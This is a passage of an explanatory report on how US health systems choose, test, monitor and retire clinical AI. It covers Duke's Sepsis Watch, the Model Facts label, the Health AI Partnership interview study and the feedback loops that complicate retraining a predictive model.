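# Mark Sendak and Colleagues on How Health Systems Govern the Adoption of AI

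## Why health systems had to govern clinical AI themselves

Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, studied how health systems in the United States choose, test, introduce and retire clinical AI. A health system is an organization that delivers care, often through several hospitals and clinics. Clinical AI is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to inform patient care, such as an alert that a patient may be getting worse. The researchers interviewed 89 people, most of them at member organizations of the Health AI Partnership, and found that each health system was working out its own rules and wanted shared ones. They sorted the choices health systems face into eight decision points. Mark Sendak, the paper's last author, is a physician who had already spent years putting such software into hospitals at Duke University,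 and one of those projects illustrates the work involved.

### Sepsis Watch and the Model Facts label

Sendak studied mathematics at UCLA and then medicine and public policy at Duke, according to *Mark Sendak, MD, MPP*, a biography from the University of North Texas Health Science Center. He leads population health and data science at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which builds new tools with hospital staff. The biography also lists financial interests connected with three companies and software licensed from Duke, so he has a stake in this market.

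Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, is hard to diagnose early and can damage organs and kill within hours or days. In October 2015, after earlier computer alerts had worn staff out without improving outcomes, Duke clinicians proposed a project to detect sepsis sooner (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). The hospital was also doing badly on a federal measure of whether patients with sepsis get a set of tests and treatments within three and six hours. The team looked for a validated machine-learning model for adults arriving in an emergency department, found none, and built its own. Cara O'Brien, a hospital physician, led the project, and Sendak was on the development team, according to Duke Health's *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*.

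The result, Sepsis Watch, had two parts. Every hour a neural network used each patient's history, vital signs, laboratory results and medications to estimate their risk of sepsis on a scale from 0 to 1. Every five minutes a separate set of rules checked whether the patient already met the criteria for sepsis. Both outputs went to a tablet carried by a rapid-response nurse, who covers emergencies across the hospital. The nurse phoned the emergency physician about every patient with sepsis or at high risk of it, and no patient went onto the treatment list until the physician had reviewed the case and agreed.

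Before the launch, the team ran a three-month silent trial, in which the model ran on live patient data but the clinicians giving care did not see its output. The team used this period to set the alert threshold, aiming for no more than four high-risk alerts an hour for the one nurse on duty. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases, 72 hours after the fact, to see whether the threshold made sense. Sepsis Watch went live on November 5, 2018. A committee of nurses, physicians and administrators oversaw it and had to approve changes to the software and to the routine around it. In one early change, the rapid-response nurse began calling the bedside nurse directly instead of calling the charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on.

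Much of the work was of that kind. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that the new system broke existing relations among staff, and that people had to repair them before the technology could work. Their view is only partly an outside one, because Elish also co-wrote Duke's own paper.

Landro (2022) reports in *How Hospitals Are Using AI To Save Lives* that Duke met the federal treatment measure for 31% of patients in the 18 months before the launch and 64% in the 15 months after it. These figures compare one hospital with its own past, and the model arrived together with staff training, the phone calls and weekly performance reports, so nobody can tell from them how much the model contributed. Sendak told Landro that deaths appeared to be down, but the final analysis was still under way.

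There is better evidence that the predictions remain accurate elsewhere. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on about 205,000 patient visits at four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960.

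The Model Facts label grew out of a different tool, a model that estimated at admission a patient's risk of dying in the hospital. The developers meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During a planning meeting, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, use a case from Microsoft Research to explain why that would be dangerous. A model there had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their risk was lower because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used such a score to allocate beds could deny these patients the treatment that had made their scores low.

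The label summarizes for clinicians, on one page, what a model does, how it was built and how they should use it. It is laid out like the product information on food and drugs and includes a section of warnings. The example label, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or to assign treatment automatically. Sendak and his co-authors offered the label as a draft for others to criticize and said it needed rigorous testing, so in 2020 it was still an open question whether busy clinicians would read it or act differently if they did. They also wanted a committee to approve each model and its label, much as hospital pharmacy committees oversee medicines.

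### How hospitals govern older technologies

Pharmacy committees are one example of organizational governance, meaning the committees, rules, roles and procedures by which a health system decides whether and how to use a technology. Kim and colleagues describe how this governance works for medicines, laboratory tests and devices. In each case, outside bodies support the hospital's own committees.

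In compounding, for example, a pharmacist mixes or alters a drug for an individual patient. Mistakes have harmed people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and devices, inspects only some of the pharmacies that compound drugs. Other bodies fill part of the gap. The US Pharmacopeia writes standards for compounding and trains pharmacists in them, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, certifies pharmacies that meet the standards.

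Oversight of laboratory tests relies on payment. When the paper appeared, a hospital laboratory could develop a test for its own use without FDA approval. But Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programs, pay only laboratories with a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). The certificate covers the laboratory as a whole, so certification depends on how people work as well as on what they use. Professional societies and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention add guidance, and accredited fellowships train the pathologists who run the laboratories.

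Devices go through more steps. The FDA reviews safety and efficacy, and the agency that runs Medicare decides what to pay. Within the health system, a value analysis committee considers requests from clinicians and keeps a list of approved devices. A group purchasing organization then negotiates a price with manufacturers on behalf of health systems, and often runs its own comparison of competing products. A small hospital with no specialist in a given device can therefore rely on judgments that better-equipped organizations have already made.

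AI that is part of a device or laboratory test can go through these same channels, though the committees may need new expertise. Much of the AI in development doesn't fit any of these channels.

### What was missing for AI in 2022

The first gap was in review before use. In December 2016, Congress excluded certain software, including some decision-support software, from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA notes in its September 2022 guidance. Duke's Sepsis Watch team made use of this exclusion. They worked with regulatory officials to make sure that the tool counted as decision support, on the grounds that clinicians weighed its output against everything else they knew about the patient.

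In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption much more narrowly than in its 2019 draft and excluded software for time-critical decisions, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The news outlet STAT concluded that sepsis warnings should now count as devices, in a headline quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). So a sepsis alert that a hospital had launched as unregulated software in 2018 could count as a device four years later, even if the hospital had changed nothing. The FDA dropped the time-critical factor in January 2026, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports.

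Payment gave little leverage either. Insurers were beginning to pay for algorithms, but almost only for those the FDA regulated as devices, and nothing like the CLIA rule covered the rest.

Buyers also had trouble finding out how well products worked. The clearest case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how researchers there tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight people to find one case.

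Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse the company of miscalculating, but a model measured this way gets credit for spotting patients whom doctors have already spotted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after treatment began. A hospital with only Epic's information sheet would have struggled to see the difference, and by then hundreds of hospitals had the model.

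Michigan could find this out because it had researchers and data to spare, which few other places did. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Kim and colleagues say that a shortage of people trained across disciplines left all but the largest research and teaching systems poorly equipped to build AI or to evaluate AI built by others. In his *Written Testimony* to the Senate Finance Committee, Sendak said that most healthcare organizations have thin or negative margins and rely entirely on the vendors of their record systems for technical help. He traced his interest in the problem to 2018, when a mentor asked him how to get AI "out of the ivory tower."

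Testing may also matter most in these places. Price (2022) argues in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* that AI is likely to behave differently in the well-resourced hospitals that develop it than in the poorly resourced ones that might use it later.

Kim and colleagues compare the safeguards for clinical AI to the "Swiss cheese" model of pandemic defense, in which every layer of protection has holes and safety comes from stacking the layers. They write that every layer for AI had large holes, which made the broad spread of poorly performing products inevitable. "Inevitable" is stronger than their evidence supports, since they did not measure how many poor products were in use. The Epic model does show that a poor product could spread widely.

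### The warning from antibiotics

The paper argues for acting early by comparing clinical AI to antibiotics. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and manufacturers mass-produced it during the Second World War. In 1945 Fleming warned in *The New York Times* that careless use would breed resistant microbes and kill people. Physicians' societies did not act together until 1997, when two of them published guidelines for preventing resistance in hospitals. In 2008 California required hospitals to review their antibiotic use. In 2017 the Joint Commission made antimicrobial stewardship programs, which oversee how a hospital prescribes these drugs, a condition of accreditation. A 2019 federal rule tied Medicare and Medicaid payment to these programs. That year, 1.27 million deaths worldwide were attributable to resistance, more than either HIV or malaria caused.

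Kim and colleagues conclude that health systems should build "algorithmic stewardship" before harm occurs. The lesson about delay is reasonable, but the death toll supports it less than it seems to, because the deaths are worldwide and the dates are American. Some resistance would also have arisen under the most careful prescribing, so late governance can't account for all 1.27 million deaths.

A deeper difference is that resistant bacteria move between hospitals with the patients who carry them, so a hospital that prescribes carefully can still be harmed by a neighbor that does not. A poor model mainly harms the patients whose care it informs, and the hospital can switch it off, which it cannot do with a resistant strain. Landro reports that the University of Michigan disabled its sepsis algorithm from April to July 2020, when the algorithm could not tell Covid from bacterial sepsis and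 nurses complained of excessive alerts.

The comparison is stronger when one company sells the same model to hundreds of hospitals, because they then share its faults. Hospitals can also be slow to stop using a faulty model. Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organizations were still using the original. That is a long delay for a known problem, though much shorter than the half century between Fleming's warning and the first guidelines.

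The same study found that two hospitals needed different alert thresholds for the same product, a reason for local governance that has no close parallel in the antibiotics story. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the revised model, Michigan would have had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. At those settings, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. A national regulator that approved the product could not have picked one threshold that suited both hospitals.

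## The 2022–2023 study: choosing and testing an AI tool

Duke Health, Mayo Clinic, the University of California, Berkeley, and the law firm DLA Piper founded the Health AI Partnership (HAIP) to help health systems make such choices. They announced it in late 2021, with funding from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership* set out a 12-month plan to ask health systems how they handled AI and turn the answers into a free online curriculum. In *Duke, Mayo Clinic, others launch innovative AI collaboration*, Miliard quoted Sendak's complaint that an email from a sales representative could get a product adopted. The partnership would cover software that informs the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients and software that ranks patients for a limited resource, such as a place in a care management program.

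The founders already held firm views. Sendak told Miliard that health systems could and must learn to judge AI for themselves, and that Duke and Mayo had separately reached very similar conclusions about how to do it. The study later found that health systems wanted shared guidance, as its leaders had expected.

HAIP launched in April 2022 with 11 healthcare organizations and two other partners, Berkeley and DLA Piper. (*Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*, a later account from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, counts ten healthcare organizations and four partners.) Six of the 11 were large academic health systems: Duke Health, Hackensack Meridian Health, Jefferson Health, Michigan Medicine, NewYork-Presbyterian and UCSF Health. Two others, Kaiser Permanente and Mayo Clinic, run hospitals in several regions. OCHIN and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation are nonprofits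 that supply technology to community health centers and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. The last was WellCare NC, a Medicaid health plan. Small hospitals were therefore represented mainly by the nonprofits that serve them.

### The design sprint and the interviews

In July and August 2022 the partnership spent six weeks with designers from the consultancy IDEO.org. They held seven online sessions, each with 15 to 30 people: one with project leaders, three with health system leaders, two with outside experts on AI ethics and one with representatives of the partner sites. Participants discussed where AI would make most sense, who would decide to use it, and what part ethics and equity might play. The designers concluded that, without shared criteria, the incentives of the people involved in a purchase outweighed safety, efficacy and equity. They also noted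 that patients had no part in these decisions. Their main product was a prototype guide built around mock decision points.

The interviews ran from April 2022 to January 2023, starting before the sprint and ending after it. Kim and colleagues chose people for their roles and found more through referrals, and everyone they approached agreed to take part. Of the 89 interviewees, 70 worked at partner sites: 34 in technical roles, 19 in operations, 12 in clinical care and five in regulation. The other 19 were outside experts. Ten of them worked on bias, three on ethics, three on community engagement, and one each on organizational behavior, regulation and credentialing.

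Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewers used a timer to give at least ten minutes to each of four stages: procurement, development, clinical integration and management after launch. The researchers coded the transcripts in two cycles, first labeling ideas and then grouping the most frequent and significant labels into themes. They arranged the themes using the decision-point framework from the sprint.

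The study's design therefore partly determined the eight decision points. The interview guide also included direct questions about how organizations choose between building and buying and when they stop using a technology, so both were likely to emerge as themes. The interviews are better evidence for what happens at each decision point than for the number of points.

Most interviewees came from the partnership's member organizations, which were mostly large, and project leaders did the interviewing. People described their own organizations' practice, and nobody checked the descriptions or measured patient outcomes. The clinicians in the sample were users or champions of AI, which leaves out those who had tried a tool and given up on it. The paper seldom gives the number of people who held a given view. A study like this can uncover problems and explain how they arise, but it can't show how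 common they are or which practices work.

Kim and colleagues call the work early-stage research. They added the outside experts to capture perspectives that were scarce among health system staff, and stopped interviewing when no new themes appeared. More interviews with similar people would probably have added little, but interviews at a rural hospital with no data scientists might still have produced new themes. Anonymity probably helped interviewees speak candidly, which is the reason STAT gives for it. The Moore Foundation also supports STAT's coverage of healthcare AI.

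### The eight decision points

1. Identify a problem and decide how much priority it deserves.
2. Set the requirements for an AI product that could help to solve it.
3. Define measures of outcomes and success.
4. Design the workflow around the product.
5. Evaluate safety, effectiveness and equity in the intended setting, before clinical use.
6. Roll the product out, with communication and training.
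7. Monitor and maintain the product and the work around it.
8. Update the product or decommission it, meaning take it out of clinical use.

The numbered stages are only loosely sequential. Interviewees said that a health system should be ready to abandon a tool at any stage, and the researchers add that concerns about safety and equity arise at every stage.

### Choosing a problem

In some health systems, frontline staff took their daily frustrations to leaders. In others, leaders looked for opportunities before anyone asked for help, and some organizations did both. Interviewees warned that when leaders start the process, they need frontline workers to explain the setting. They also pointed out that the people who use a tool may not be the ones who benefit from it. Users who aren't consulted early may have little reason to take on the extra work.

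Vendors often approached health systems, and a clinical leader who knew a company could start buying its product without a central evaluation. One technical interviewee said that faculty members sometimes brought AI tools into their own departments this way, and that colleagues found out only later that the tools had not been through the risk and security assessments. Some organizations responded by setting up committees with authority over the whole enterprise.

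Some health systems ranked problems centrally, while others let each business unit set its own priorities within common criteria. The criteria included the severity of the condition, the number of patients affected and the fit with the organization's strategy. One interviewee's test was "harm, heat and heart": figures showing that care is going badly, pressure to respond, and stories that move people.

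Departments with more resources, such as radiology or cardiology, were better placed to spot and pursue opportunities, so their problems could be ranked ahead of those of pediatrics or women's health. Duke uses an open competition, described in Hasan and Sendak's slide presentation *Organizational Governance of AI* (2024). Executives name four or five priorities, frontline staff propose projects, and reviewers pick about 20 for oral pitches and then about ten to go ahead. This gives poorer departments a chance to have their projects chosen, though their proposals still need the support of leaders who control resources.

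Even a problem worth solving may not need AI. Interviewees described many cases where software with simple decision rules would do the job, cost less and be easier to understand.

### Setting requirements, and building or buying

Interviewees said that before adopting AI, a health system needs money, time, usable data, IT infrastructure, any required regulatory approval, and staff who know data science, software engineering and clinical care. Departments often duplicated each other's work when assessing whether all this was in place, and many interviewees wanted to centralize the assessments.

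Checking a vendor's product was harder. Health systems wanted to know whether anyone had validated it on patients like theirs, whether it worked equally well for different groups, and whether it would fit their computer systems. Vendors often didn't have the documentation or wouldn't share it. HAIP members later helped write a vendor disclosure framework because vendors weren't providing enough information for procurement decisions, as Sendak explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework*.

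FDA authorization does not settle the question for a buyer either. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

Some health systems avoided the documentation problem by building their own tools. They could then see how the model worked and train it on their own patients, provided they had enough data and expertise. Others bought a tool because a valid product already existed or because they lacked the staff to build one, and they could put the effort they saved into implementation. But adapting a product to a new setting could cost more than building one, and buyers could still worry about legal liability. Sending patient data to the cloud for vendors' tools could also cause difficulties.

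Building an AI tool takes a lot of data preparation, which is easy to overlook. Hasan and Sendak report that Duke ran 389 checks for missing, wrongly formatted or implausible data before training a model to predict sepsis in children. A model to predict immune-related side effects needed 1,034 checks.

### Defining success

Interviewees distinguished the model's performance from the project's success. To measure performance, they cited standard statistics such as sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. They wanted a successful project to improve patient outcomes, reduce staff workload or lower costs. People within one organization often disagreed about which of these outcomes counted as success. One clinical interviewee said that clinicians might talk about quality of life while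 the business side talked about fewer readmissions.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition. With a sensitivity of 80%, the tool catches 40 of them and misses ten. With a specificity of 90%, it wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Staff therefore get 135 alerts, of which 40 are right:

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

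This share is the positive predictive value. Hasan and Sendak divide 1 by it to get the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one case, which here is about 3.4. That number depends on the hospital as well as the tool. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14% of alerts would be right. A hospital can therefore get far more false alarms than it expected even if the vendor reports both statistics honestly.

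The overall figures can also hide a difference between groups of patients. Suppose that 40 of the original 50 cases are in group A and ten are in group B:

| Group | Cases | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 34 | 6 | 15% |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would not know that the tool misses cases in group B at more than twice the rate. One of the experts on bias favored the miss rate because it shows who needs something and isn't getting it. An operational interviewee said comparing results across groups was probably the one test that even a hospital with very few resources should do.

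Group B's ten cases are a small sample, however. If the ten misses fell at random among all 50 patients, four or more would land in group B about one time in ten. The hospital would need more cases from group B before it could be confident that the gap was real. Interviewees recommended testing on underserved populations as well as on a large representative sample. Where a gap persists, they suggested adjusting the alert threshold. A lower threshold for group B would catch more of its cases but also produce more false alerts.

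The interviews produced some agreement on checking results by group, but no consensus on how to assess whether a new tool would worsen health inequities. Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* that this remained true even after they had added experts on ethics and bias.

### Designing the workflow

An accurate tool can fail because it doesn't fit the way people work. One of the bias experts described software that completed emergency triage notes automatically. Its suggestions were "pretty spot on," but it didn't suit clinicians' routine and was less popular than expected. A clinical interviewee objected to models that depend on a measurement nurses don't always record. Adding another alert to tell nurses to record it would make more work for the people the model was supposed to help.

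The usual remedy was to involve users early. One health system asked its nurses where to put the monitors and how to make the tool least burdensome. Others tested the display with users or reduced the output to a single number or color in the patient's record.

It is less clear how much to change existing routines. Interviewees generally wanted the new workflow to stay close to the old one so that staff had less to adjust to. But Hasan and Sendak advise, "Don't rely on existing workflows," and quote a rapid-response nurse who welcomed "a totally new job title." Small changes are easier to introduce, but some tools, like Sepsis Watch, require tasks that no existing job includes.

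### Testing before use

Many organizations told the researchers that they needed silent trials. Some also compared a model's output with patient charts or ran a pilot with a small number of patients. This testing could take many months. A silent trial can measure accuracy or, as with Sepsis Watch, set an alert threshold. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that hospitals can also use one to test the workflow and look for unfairness between local groups of patients.

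For example, earlier tests had missed a fault in Duke's model for sepsis in children. In *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe training the model on 17,491 hospital encounters and testing it on 6,545 later ones, where it reached an AUC of 0.937. They expected about two alarms a day, but in a two-month silent trial the model produced about 30 a day and flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

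The cause was how the team had prepared the training data. They had cut off each septic child's record when the child met the definition of sepsis, which shortened the average record from about 460 hours to 40. Records for children without sepsis averaged 77 hours. The team then padded the shorter records with zeros to a standard length of 168 hours, and a later step in the model's calculations preserved information about how many zeros there were. The model therefore learned to treat a short record as a sign of sepsis, but in live use every child who has just arrived has a short record.

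Testing on later patients did not expose the fault because the team gave the model each record all at once, rather than hour by hour as a hospital would. The team removed the faulty step and retrained the model before any clinician had seen an alarm. The retrained model's AUC on past data was 0.782, which might still look respectable, but another measure, which reflects the share of alerts that are correct across the range of thresholds, fell from 0.440 to 0.01.

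The value of a silent trial depends on how thoroughly its results are checked. In the invented hospital, staff could review the 135 alerts and learn that 95 were false. To find the ten missed cases, and the gap between groups A and B, someone would also have to check the 865 patients who triggered no alert. Published trials often skip such work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical statistics, but far fewer compared the model's output with what clinicians on the spot found. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden, one of the review's authors, says she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

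Several experts in the HAIP interviews doubted that medical records are a reliable standard for checking a model. Patients who have had poor access to care may look sicker from the start, and a model can learn to treat that as normal. One organization had physicians judge the same cases independently, then compared how often they agreed with each other and with the model. The interviewee who described this admitted that there was no defined threshold for how much agreement was enough.

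Interviewees were also concerned that the evaluators were typically business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care, and they insisted that clinicians take part.

After the evaluation, a health system has to integrate the tool or abandon it. Interviewees had seen projects stop because the tool cost too much, would not work with other systems or failed in a pilot. One organization dropped a model after a silent trial because the benefit did not justify the expense and nobody was going to set up the care needed after an alert. Others had no standard way to decide and asked for one. Hasan and Sendak describe later work with an institution on its AI governance, based on interviews with 12 people there. They report strong data infrastructure and engaged clinicians, but a lack of internal validation.

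The outside expert on regulation doubted that most health systems made a considered decision when their record-system vendor offered a new AI feature. The expert said they clicked the box to turn it on, reasoning, "Sounds like it's useful. Let's go for it." This was one person's impression of health systems in general, and the study could not test it because its sample came mainly from HAIP's own members.

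## The 2022–2023 study: rollout, monitoring and retirement

Once a tool has passed its tests, its users need to be told about it. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that a rollout plan should explain when the tool will arrive, who will use it and how, where to get help and how to send comments to the developers. Health systems announced tools by email, on websites and in meetings, and announcements worked better when they came from a clinician or leader staff trusted. Interviewees also suggested introducing a tool in stages, so that an unforeseen fault would affect fewer patients.

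One technical interviewee said that a tool was launched with a lot of communication, but that monitoring then showed people weren't using it.

### Training and trust

Staff often trained through online courses and webinars. Many had heard of AI but knew little about it, and interviewees wondered whether they should also teach the basics. One of the bias experts suggested gathering clinicians in a room to work through about ten prepared cases with the tool.

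Interviewees wanted clinicians to trust a tool enough to use it, but not so much that they stopped checking it. One health system added a report showing the five factors that contributed most to a patient's score, because clinicians wanted to know what the score was based on. Others showed users evidence from their own hospital or asked for their input early in the project. These methods mostly build trust, and interviewees said less about how to limit it.

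The outside expert on regulation doubted that anyone could make a tool accurate enough for doctors to use but wrong often enough to keep them alert. Doctors stop paying attention to a tool that is nearly always right, and they don't use one that is often wrong. Keeping a tool between the two would be hard, and checking it might be a poor use of doctors' time.

Later evidence supports the worry about over-reliance. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The figure may not apply to risk alerts, since responding to an alert is a different task from checking a draft. But many tools, including Sepsis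 Watch, also rely on a physician's review as a safeguard.

### What health systems monitored

Technical monitoring checks whether the model still performs as intended. It mainly looks for drift, a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, care or data. One expert on bias mentioned mundane causes, such as a new format for diagnosis codes and a change of x-ray machines.

Operational monitoring checks whether staff still use the tool as planned. The biggest difficulty was turnover, because new staff need training and often don't know which tools are available. Newer tools also displace older ones. One technical interviewee said staff weren't looking for anything new because "they can barely keep up with what they have to do." Interviewees recommended documenting every tool thoroughly and creating jobs dedicated to operational monitoring.

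Outcome monitoring covers patients' health, equity, costs and staff satisfaction. Health systems often introduce a model together with new treatment protocols and duties, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch, so they struggle to isolate the model's effect. One team working on depression planned to track referrals and patients' long-term outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. The team reasoned that if the model worked, patients would get treatment and the predicted outcome would change.

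Reviews ranged in frequency from round-the-clock to once every three years. Some of that variation may be sensible, since a sepsis alert needs closer attention than a long-term planning tool, but the paper does not list each tool's schedule. With three years between reviews, a fault could last almost that long unless somebody happened to notice it.

Interviewees wanted channels for users to report problems, and extra checks after an update or a change of equipment. One technical interviewee doubted that users could work out what was going wrong and wanted technical support at all hours, which is expensive.

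### Who is responsible

Interviewees reported that nobody was clearly responsible for looking after a tool once it was in use. Many recommended a central group with its own resources. A clinical interviewee proposed sharing responsibility among a clinician, the developer or vendor, and a statistician, and said the statistician was usually missing. An expert on bias pointed out that the clinician leading a project already has a full-time job.

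Three years later, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) reported in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that clear accountability for each tool was still often lacking. Their white paper, from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy and Duke Health's AI governance program, draws on a workshop and on conversations with health systems and others. They found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI.

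Hospitals' systems for reporting safety problems depend on someone noticing them. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually can't see that an AI tool was involved, and clinicians may blame the harm on something else. A faulty tool can therefore make the same error with many patients before anyone connects the cases.

Duke staff can now flag an event in the safety reporting system as possibly involving AI. A clinician who understands AI then joins the investigation, along with the tool's two designated owners, one for its clinical use and one for the model. Nicoleta Economou, who directs this program, co-wrote the white paper, which does not include figures on how many problems the flag has caught. Ratwani called a similar mechanism at MedStar "a weak solution," because users may not connect a problem with the AI. MedStar is also working toward testing its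 tools regularly.

Joyce and colleagues also recommend deciding before launch who makes the final safety decisions, when to pause the tool, and how staff will work without it. They want the team that oversees a tool to be separate from the team that introduces it.

Stanford Health Care uses a similar approach. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) explain that its monitoring plans specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and how. They acknowledge that the effort and cost are a problem for health systems with limited resources. Bryan Health, another of the white paper's examples, has five groups that assess tools before launch but is still working out how to oversee them afterwards.

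Some health systems have thus done what interviewees recommended in 2022, but the white paper was not a survey, so it can't show how many. The problem remained in November 2026, when Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, urged buyers to decide who could take an AI device offline (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026)).

### Updating and retiring a tool

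Many interviewees had never updated or decommissioned a model, so this part of the study mostly describes what they would do, not what they had done. They said they would consider updating a model if clinical care, the results of treatment or the computer systems changed. They would consider retiring one that performed poorly, raised safety concerns, had a better replacement, no longer helped or lost its funding. A serious safety problem would require an urgent decision, but if the model had no clear owner, it was unclear who would make it.

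An operational interviewee said that decommissioning was "Really, really hard." In a rare example, some organizations retired software they had used to manage hospital capacity early in the COVID-19 pandemic, once they no longer found it useful. This was relatively easy because the emergency that had justified the software had passed.

Health systems have since retired other tools, according to *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* in Becker's Hospital Review. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that directed patients to care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available. Most of the other examples were administrative tools, so they offer little evidence of how a hospital would retire a predictive alert that nurses rely on.

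### Why a hospital cannot simply retrain a model

One technical interviewee argued that you can't update a model by retraining it on newer records, because the model has changed the system it was built to predict.

In a hypothetical case, a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Staff act on the alerts and prevent 20 of those cases. The records show only the other 20 deteriorations, so the tool's success makes its share of correct alerts appear to fall from 40% to 20%. Real drift could produce the same figures, and the hospital would then be right to repair or retire the tool.

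If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model learns that such patients deteriorate only 20% of the time and gives them lower scores. Some of them then fall below the alert threshold, so staff don't act, and the deterioration that the old model helped to prevent starts happening again.

The tool's apparent sensitivity falls too. Suppose ten other patients deteriorate without an alert. The tool identified 40 of the 50 patients who were going to deteriorate, or 80%, but its sensitivity calculated from the records is 20 of 30, or 67%.

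Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, propose estimating the prevented cases and adding them back. If the invented hospital has 1,000 patients, the tool flags 10% of them and lowers the overall rate of deterioration by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The corrected share of correct alerts is:

0.20 + (0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40

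Nobody can observe the 0.02, so the hospital has to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff have given it since the tool arrived. If the estimate leaves out something that affects both treatment and outcome, the correction will be wrong, and the hospital has no way to test for this. The method worked well in simulations, but it can't yet handle more than one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't work for a tool like Sepsis Watch, which makes predictions every hour.

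Another simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions, tested the effects of retraining. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the study, co-authored by Karandeep Singh, who had helped test Epic's sepsis model. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, meaning it raised more false alarms, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical* (2023). Tools could also spoil the data for one another. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a model for kidney injury was already in use.

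Withholding treatment because of a prediction can have the opposite effect and make a model appear accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers a machine to oxygenate the blood only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. As more such patients die, a retrained model puts their chance at 0%. The model appears accurate, although some of these patients might have lived with treatment. A hospital therefore can't decide whether to keep a tool based on accuracy alone.

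A hospital can measure a tool's effect by withholding its output from randomly chosen patients, but this becomes ethically difficult once the tool is part of normal care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or go without it. Such trials can take years, and care may change in the meantime. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend at least tracking which patients the predictions affected. "You can't do that" is therefore too strong as a general rule, but a hospital that retrains a model without knowing how it changed care risks making the model worse.

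### The argument for shared standards

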